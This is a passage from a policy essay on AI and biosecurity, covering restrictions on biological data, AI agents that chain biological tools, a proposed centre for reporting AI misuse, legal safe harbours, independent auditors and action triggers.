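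Maiwald and colleagues studied only one family of models, and they measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The cost of restoring this predictive ability rose with the size of the model and might become a real obstacle for much larger ones. For the models they tested, however, leaving data that anyone can download out of training gives little lasting protection.

The same experiment gives some support for controlling new data. The models learned about a family of viruses mainly from that family's own proteins, so someone without that data would find it harder to restore the ability. Bloomfield and colleagues expect laboratory measurements of how viruses behave to matter most, but they note that some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If future models can predict the other behaviours from public sequences, restricting the measurements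 will achieve much less.

### AI agents that combine several tools

NTI's framework gives each tool a risk level, but tools that are fairly harmless separately could be dangerous together. An AI agent, a general AI model that can plan a task and carry it out with other software, could combine them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published in July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that agents could create this kind of problem by linking biological tools.

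An agent might use one tool to design proteins and another to predict which are stable, then plan the experiments. This would save a vaccine team a lot of work. It could also help someone who doesn't know which tools to choose or how to pass results between them, a difficulty that currently gives some protection against misuse. When the user is an expert, the Forum is more concerned that agents could make more advanced designs practical.

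*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, found that the seven agents it tested could choose biological tools and begin to operate them. These abilities are some way short of designing something dangerous, and the study recommends testing the agents' design abilities next. Building safeguards into each tool may not help much, since *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found them ineffective against current agents.

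A tool's risk therefore depends partly on what other software is available, which can change after the tool's release. Lookout's makers could tighten the checks on a hosted version if a new agent made it more dangerous, but could not recall copies people had already downloaded. The Forum also warns that agents may learn to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software. Developers should assess a tool together with the software people are likely to use with it, and repeat the assessment when much better agents appear.

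AI companies can monitor how agents use biological tools in ways that universities cannot. If a user's agent runs on a company's servers, the company may see which tools it calls, what code it writes and what data it opens, even when the tools' makers cannot. The Forum recommends monitoring this activity separately from chatbot conversations, because the warning signs may be spread over many steps. Companies could also test new agents with common biological tools before release, and give vetted defenders access to the riskier combinations of agents and tools first.

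### The dispute over open release

Scientists have good reasons to publish their tools and data. Other researchers need them to check results and improve on the work, and many journals and funders require scientists to share them. One US national laboratory told Carter and Butchello that after it restricted access to a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the country, it found few journals willing to publish its results.

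Managed access can still allow reviewers to check research. A platform could give them the full model when they need it, and *Science* has already published Microsoft's DNA-screening study with its sensitive data under IBBIS's control. Academic incentives may be the harder problem. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, points out that these committees took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement. Most committees would give little credit for a restricted release, which also costs more to maintain. Funders could change this fairly cheaply by treating managed release as a proper research output.

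Fairness is another argument for openness. Checks based on publications and well-known employers favour scientists at rich, established institutions and especially disadvantage those in poorer countries. Several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one thought that a person should assess what applicants provide, rather than an automated system. Carter and Butchello also argue that a downloadable model is not accessible to someone without the computers or technical skill to run it, so a free hosted version could reach more people. That is a good reply if the service is free and answers applications quickly, but a badly funded one could leave scientists in poorer countries without access.

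Sceptics can also question whether the danger justifies these drawbacks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative. Much more evidence has appeared since, but Maiwald and colleagues note that there is still no established way to convert a biological model's test scores into a level of risk. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, one of the researchers behind the data levels, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*) that people have repeatedly failed to predict AI's progress, and that it is worth preventing the worst outcomes even without knowing when they might happen.

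Governments could instead control the laboratory work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US policy of July 2026 on high-risk research partly does this by covering plans to make a dangerous agent developed on a computer. Such a rule will restrain honest scientists but not someone planning an attack, who will not ask for permission.

The best argument for controlling access is that a government can lift a restriction later, but nobody can recall a published dataset. It is strongest for tools like Lookout and for new measurements of unusually dangerous variants, because few people need them and they are hard to produce. It is much weaker for ordinary virus sequences, which many laboratories use and anyone with a sample and a sequencing machine can produce.

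Restrictions could do the most damage at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how the virus entered human cells, and the data levels might have restricted much of that work. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the controls for a pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak", but in early January nobody knew how significant the outbreak would be. It would be safer to lift the controls automatically as soon as a health agency reports an unexplained cluster of cases, and let the board decide afterwards whether to restore them.

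## Proposals for a shared reporting centre, legal protection and outside oversight

An AI company that becomes concerned about a biologist among its users may now have to contact the FBI, its competitors, a DNA maker and a state emergency office separately, under different rules. Most of these channels are voluntary, so a company or a new government can abandon them. A shared reporting centre could last longer. It would receive reports from many companies, have specialists analyse them, and warn whoever could act.

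### What would happen to a report

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, describes a shared reporting centre for dangerous abilities in AI models. Developers, hired evaluators, government testers and independent researchers would report these abilities to a "coordinator", which would pass the important reports to organisations that could respond. For reports about biological weapons, those organisations might include the US health department and companies that make DNA.

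An early report is meant to give defenders time before a model's dangerous ability becomes widely known. This works only if would-be attackers either haven't heard of the ability or can't get a model that has it. If people have already downloaded the model, the report mainly gives governments a head start on countermeasures.

The centre could also handle reports about users. Suppose Alder, the fictional company that warned its competitor Birch about a banned user, wants to report that user to the centre. It would send the dates, the pattern of behaviour, whether its model answered, and its virologist's opinion. It would withhold the user's name, the conversation and the wording that got past its filter. The centre could use a case number to request more details.

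A virologist at the centre would judge whether the model's help mattered, and an AI specialist would judge whether other models had the same weakness. They might notice that two more companies had reported similar behaviour that month and that a DNA maker had refused a related order. The centre could then tell every AI company what to look for, including start-ups outside the Frontier Model Forum.

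Without names, the analysts could not tell whether one person was behind all these reports. The companies could send hashes of account details, made with a secret key that the centre did not hold. If two hashes matched, the centre could advise the companies to take the case to the FBI. This would still miss a careful plotter who used a new address each time. Experts at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* supported ways of sharing information that protect privacy.

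The centre should also tell Alder whether others had seen the same thing, whether its virologist was right, and what anyone did about it. Otherwise Alder, like the banks, would rarely hear what became of its reports. The US civilian cybersecurity agency's playbook for sharing information on AI security incidents (CISA, 2025) sets out what the agency does with what it receives. A biological centre could likewise promise to handle reports in specific ways before asking anyone to submit them.

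In 2024 the Future of Life Institute proposed going further and requiring developers to provide an information exchange with documents about how they build and release their models. Analysts could use some of this material, but most of it would do little to stop an attacker, and the exchange would have to guard a large collection of trade secrets. It would be better to require reports only of dangerous answers from models and leave other sharing voluntary.

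### Who should run the centre

| Host | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Police or intelligence unit | Can investigate people and check secret evidence | Companies and scientists may fear that every report will start an investigation |
| Civilian agency | Can bring together health, science and security officials | Depends on yearly budgets and political support |
| Industry exchange | Already has the companies' trust, so it can start quickly | Its members decide who joins and what to publish |
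| Independent non-profit | Can include universities, DNA makers and foreign companies | Has no legal powers and needs steady funding |

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* prefers a coordinator inside the US government but accepts that one outside government might work. Events since 2024 make a government host look riskier. The federal centre that tests AI models has lost several directors. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA has been missing from public discussion of the president's new AI task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with the operators of essential services without CISA.

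The US government has already proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. Companies in an industry use an ISAC to warn one another about threats, mostly to their computers. Under the 2025 AI Action Plan, the Department of Homeland Security, the federal AI testing centre and the national cyber director's office were to create an AI-ISAC, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date.

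The White House has since announced other groups, including one that brings AI developers together with providers of essential services to share information about computer vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). An AI-ISAC with a similar focus would know how to respond to a stolen model, but it might have nobody who could assess a model's answer about a biological virus.

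The biology industry's own exchange, BIO-ISAC, also concentrates on cybersecurity. MTEC's *Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center* describes it as a non-profit with at most 50 employees that shares threat intelligence, trains staff and advises laboratories on protecting their devices and data. Food Safety Magazine's *A Biosurveillance Ecosystem for Food Safety and National Resilience* proposes expanding BIO-ISAC's mission to help build a network that monitors disease in people, animals and food. This would bring BIO-ISAC closer to biodefence, although detecting outbreaks requires different skills from reviewing chatbot conversations.

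IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing exchanges. IT-ISAC is one of them, so it has a stake in the outcome, but the slow progress of the AI-ISAC supports its case. A non-profit could start with a few biologists attached to an existing exchange and receive only reports without names. Companies would still send cases about identifiable people directly to the FBI.

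Separating the two kinds of report would also reduce a legal risk. A court might treat a biological centre with special legal powers and access to conversations as an arm of the government, as a court did with the child-abuse clearing house in the *Ackerman* case. The risk would be much lower for a centre that never opened users' messages.

### Protecting the report without excusing the failure

Companies have several legal reasons not to report incidents. A user might sue for breach of privacy, or for defamation if the company's suspicion proves wrong. A victim's lawyers might use the report to show that the company knew its safeguards had failed, and a regulator might use it to justify a fine. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software.

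A good law would protect a company from lawsuits for reporting a failure, but the company could still be held liable for the failure itself. American aviation has worked roughly this way since the 1970s. A pilot who promptly tells NASA about an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, and NASA removes the pilot's name before sharing the lesson. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

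The law could protect AI companies from lawsuits over honest reports and stop regulators from fining them on the evidence of a voluntary report alone. It should not protect a company that knowingly sends a false report, hands over a whole conversation when a summary would do, or destroys its records. A voluntary report should not replace one that another law requires.

Outside researchers need protection as well, because testing a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of use. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a legal safe harbour for research on generative AI platforms. In biology, it should cover reporting a jailbreak to the developer or the centre, but not publishing a working one.

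Some proposals would also protect companies from liability for the harm itself. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government oversees, in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this kind of immunity a "carrot". In principle, a company with this protection can be more open about its weaknesses.

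In the Tumbler Ridge case, a law protecting honest reports would not have helped OpenAI, because it made no report. Immunity for customers' misuse might have helped, but it would also have removed one of OpenAI's main reasons to regret staying silent, and the victims' best chance of compensation, since attackers can rarely pay. If Congress does limit liability for harm, it should also create a no-fault compensation fund for victims, which ARI calls the "net".

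### What the cybersecurity law teaches

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of computer attacks with one another and with the government. It protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) explains. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The act might cover a jailbreak, since it applies to methods of defeating a security control, but it almost certainly doesn't cover a description of someone's virology questions. Extending the protection to information about biological threats would require an amendment or a separate law.

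Congress has also weakened the act by letting it expire in the autumn of 2025 and since then reviving it for only a few months at a time. The latest extension ran to 11 December 2026. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House introduced a spending bill with another short extension three days before that date, and that the act has lapsed a handful of times in two years. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul would accept a long renewal only if it included a provision on speech.

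Banks and utilities want the protection to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). This is reasonable because a company is unlikely to build a reporting system around a protection that may expire next month.

The government has weakened protection in another way. Homeland Security created a new council for confidential talks with industry but left out the liability protection that its predecessor gave participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, wants the government to address the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

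But legal protection isn't enough by itself. Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of warnings passing through the department's automated sharing system had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, even though the 2015 act was in force throughout. Companies also need to believe that someone will read their warnings and send back something useful.

### The Belfer Center's recommendations

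Voluntary reporting would still depend on companies choosing to look for misuse. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall and McQuade (2026) propose making more of this work compulsory. They want federal rules for advanced AI models and automated laboratories that exceed set levels of computing power and biological ability. Developers would have to test for biological risks before release, monitor for misuse afterwards, and report incidents. A federal body such as the AI testing centre would set the standards.

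Considering biological ability as well as computing power improves on the American state laws, which use computing power alone. But if the rules covered only models that exceeded both thresholds, they would miss a small model that was very good at virology. Congress should cover any model with dangerous biological ability, regardless of its computing power. Monitoring after release would also do little about downloaded models, so tests before release matter most for them.

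Organisations that commissioned independent audits, tested their safeguards thoroughly and screened DNA sequences could receive tax credits, preference in government contracts, and "liability safe harbors". Tax credits and contracts are safer rewards than legal protection, because a company would have a strong reason to find a lenient auditor if an audit also protected it from lawsuits.

Sherwood-Randall and McQuade also want the government to designate biotechnology as critical infrastructure, with Homeland Security and the defence and health departments sharing responsibility. The designation would support regular exchanges about threats. A separate proposal would designate AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). If both were adopted, a report about an AI model and a virus could belong to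 either sector. Whatever the formal arrangement, one office should be responsible for taking such reports.

### Choosing independent auditors

Another Belfer Center report, *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, explains how independent audits might work. The government would decide what safety results it wanted and license private firms to check whether developers achieved them. Developers would fund the system but could not choose their auditors or pay them directly. The report warns that auditors who depended on the companies they assessed could repeat the failures of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. It also calls for limits on auditors taking jobs with developers they have audited.

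The report considers two main alternatives. Compulsory insurance would reward safer companies with lower premiums, but insurers would struggle to price a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Direct government licensing would be more binding, but Congress is slow, and agencies would compete with AI companies for the same few experts. Licensed auditors would also struggle to hire experts, especially in biology, where they need people who understand both viruses and AI models.

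Auditors could read a random sample of the accounts that a company flagged but decided not to report. A reporting centre could not do this because it sees only what companies send. It would never have learned of the hundreds of poison and weapons requests that OpenAI did not report, though an auditor might have found them before The Wall Street Journal did.

### Deciding in advance when to act

A report is of little use if officials then spend weeks arguing about whether it is serious. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, describes how his team avoided such an argument in 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. Nearby emergency rooms showed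 no unusual rise in cases, so Panjabi advised waiting.

Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI and biology, each with an action attached:

- If someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement, independent evaluators should test models before release.
- If a worrying AI-generated sequence appears in a DNA order or an automated laboratory, biological design tools need watermarks and tracing.
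- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, DNA makers, remote laboratories and makers of benchtop machines should screen more widely.

Panjabi is looking for signs that people can turn a chatbot's dangerous answers into physical work, so the list deliberately omits the answers themselves. Those answers could still be reported to a centre, where analysts could study them without treating each one as a national emergency.

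The proposed triggers are better than the actions attached to them. Pre-release testing is one way officials would discover that novices were succeeding, so it has to begin before the trigger. Watermarks cannot help trace a sequence designed before they existed. In the Cambodian case, the trigger would have led to an immediate decision about vaccines. For a suspicious DNA order, an equivalent response might be for the supplier to hold the order, the FBI to contact the buyer within a day, and AI companies to search for related accounts.

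Officials could also require less evidence for actions that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as holding a parcel for two days. Buying millions of vaccine doses costs far more, so it should require stronger proof.

Public statements show why it helps to define thresholds first. According to Panjabi, Bill Gates has warned that AI crossed a threshold for biological attacks this year. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on such attacks, told Axios in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Gates and Guerra may mean different thresholds, but an official could not tell from either statement what to do next.

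President Trump and leaders of some of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence on 6 October. The accord is voluntary, and Panjabi notes that it largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. For biological AI tools, RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026) proposes "if-then" rules that match specific abilities with prepared responses. It found no existing mechanism that ties safeguards to particular advances in this way.

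### Surveillance, stolen data and cost

A reporting centre could turn into a surveillance system. When Congress debated the 2015 cybersecurity act, Senator Ron Wyden warned that an information-sharing bill without adequate privacy protection would be "a surveillance bill by another name". A biological centre might start by collecting reports about weapons and later receive requests for the names of everyone who studies a politically unpopular virus. The best protection is to keep names out of the centre, so that officials cannot obtain them from it. The law should also limit what the government may do with reports, and the centre should publish how many requests it receives.

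Collecting reports in one place would also attract thieves. In January 2024 intruders broke into a system at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that held security information about sites storing dangerous chemicals. The agency found no evidence that they had taken any data. To limit what a thief could gain, the biological centre's files should describe how models behaved but leave out working jailbreaks and dangerous answers.

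The centre need not be expensive. Twenty specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $5 million a year, though that is still half of what the federal AI testing centre receives. Government funding can also be withdrawn. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes that state and local governments have had to take on more of their own cyber defence after changes in federal support for their exchange. AI companies could fund the centre through a levy based on revenue, set by law so that they could not withhold the money after an unwelcome warning.

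Critics of complex regulation, including Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, argue that it favours large companies, which can afford the lawyers and auditors. This objection applies more to compulsory audits than to the reporting centre. In response, the Belfer Center proposes scaling the requirements to a model's abilities and the risks of its release. A free reporting centre could help small companies, because a start-up without a virologist could consult the centre's. But large companies should not control the centre's board, or they might write reporting standards that only they could meet.

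### How to tell whether it works

Sherwood-Randall and McQuade want Congress to set required detection times for disease monitoring. A reporting centre could have similar targets, such as reading every report within a day and sending any urgent warning within three days. Several other metrics would show whether the effort was worthwhile, and some data has already been published for a few of them.

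| Measure | What has been published |
|---|---|
| Time from detection to warning | Isolated cases, such as the roughly three months before Australia learned of the Medicare breach |
| Share of reports acted on | A 2018 bank survey, with follow-up on about 4% of reports; OpenAI's total of police referrals, without outcomes |
| False alarms | Anthropic's reversal of about 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, covering misuse of every kind |
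| Weaknesses repaired | Microsoft's work on DNA screening, including how long the repairs took and how well they worked |
| Defensive projects completed | OpenAI's list of four initial partners and their plans, but no results |

None of these figures measures how much AI companies share biological warnings with each other. The false-alarm figure also misses the many people who are wrongly banned but never appeal. California's first annual totals and OpenAI's promised safety reports, both due from 2027, may add some numbers. But it is hard to judge the quality of reports from a total alone, and a centre that judged itself by how many reports it received would encourage companies to send weak ones.

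Real plots are so rare that even an ineffective centre could go years without missing one. An independent auditor could test the centre by arranging for several companies to send it invented reports about the same fictional plotter, without telling the analysts it was a test. The auditor would record whether the analysts connected the reports and how long they took to warn anyone. The researchers who ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus tested DNA makers in much the same way.
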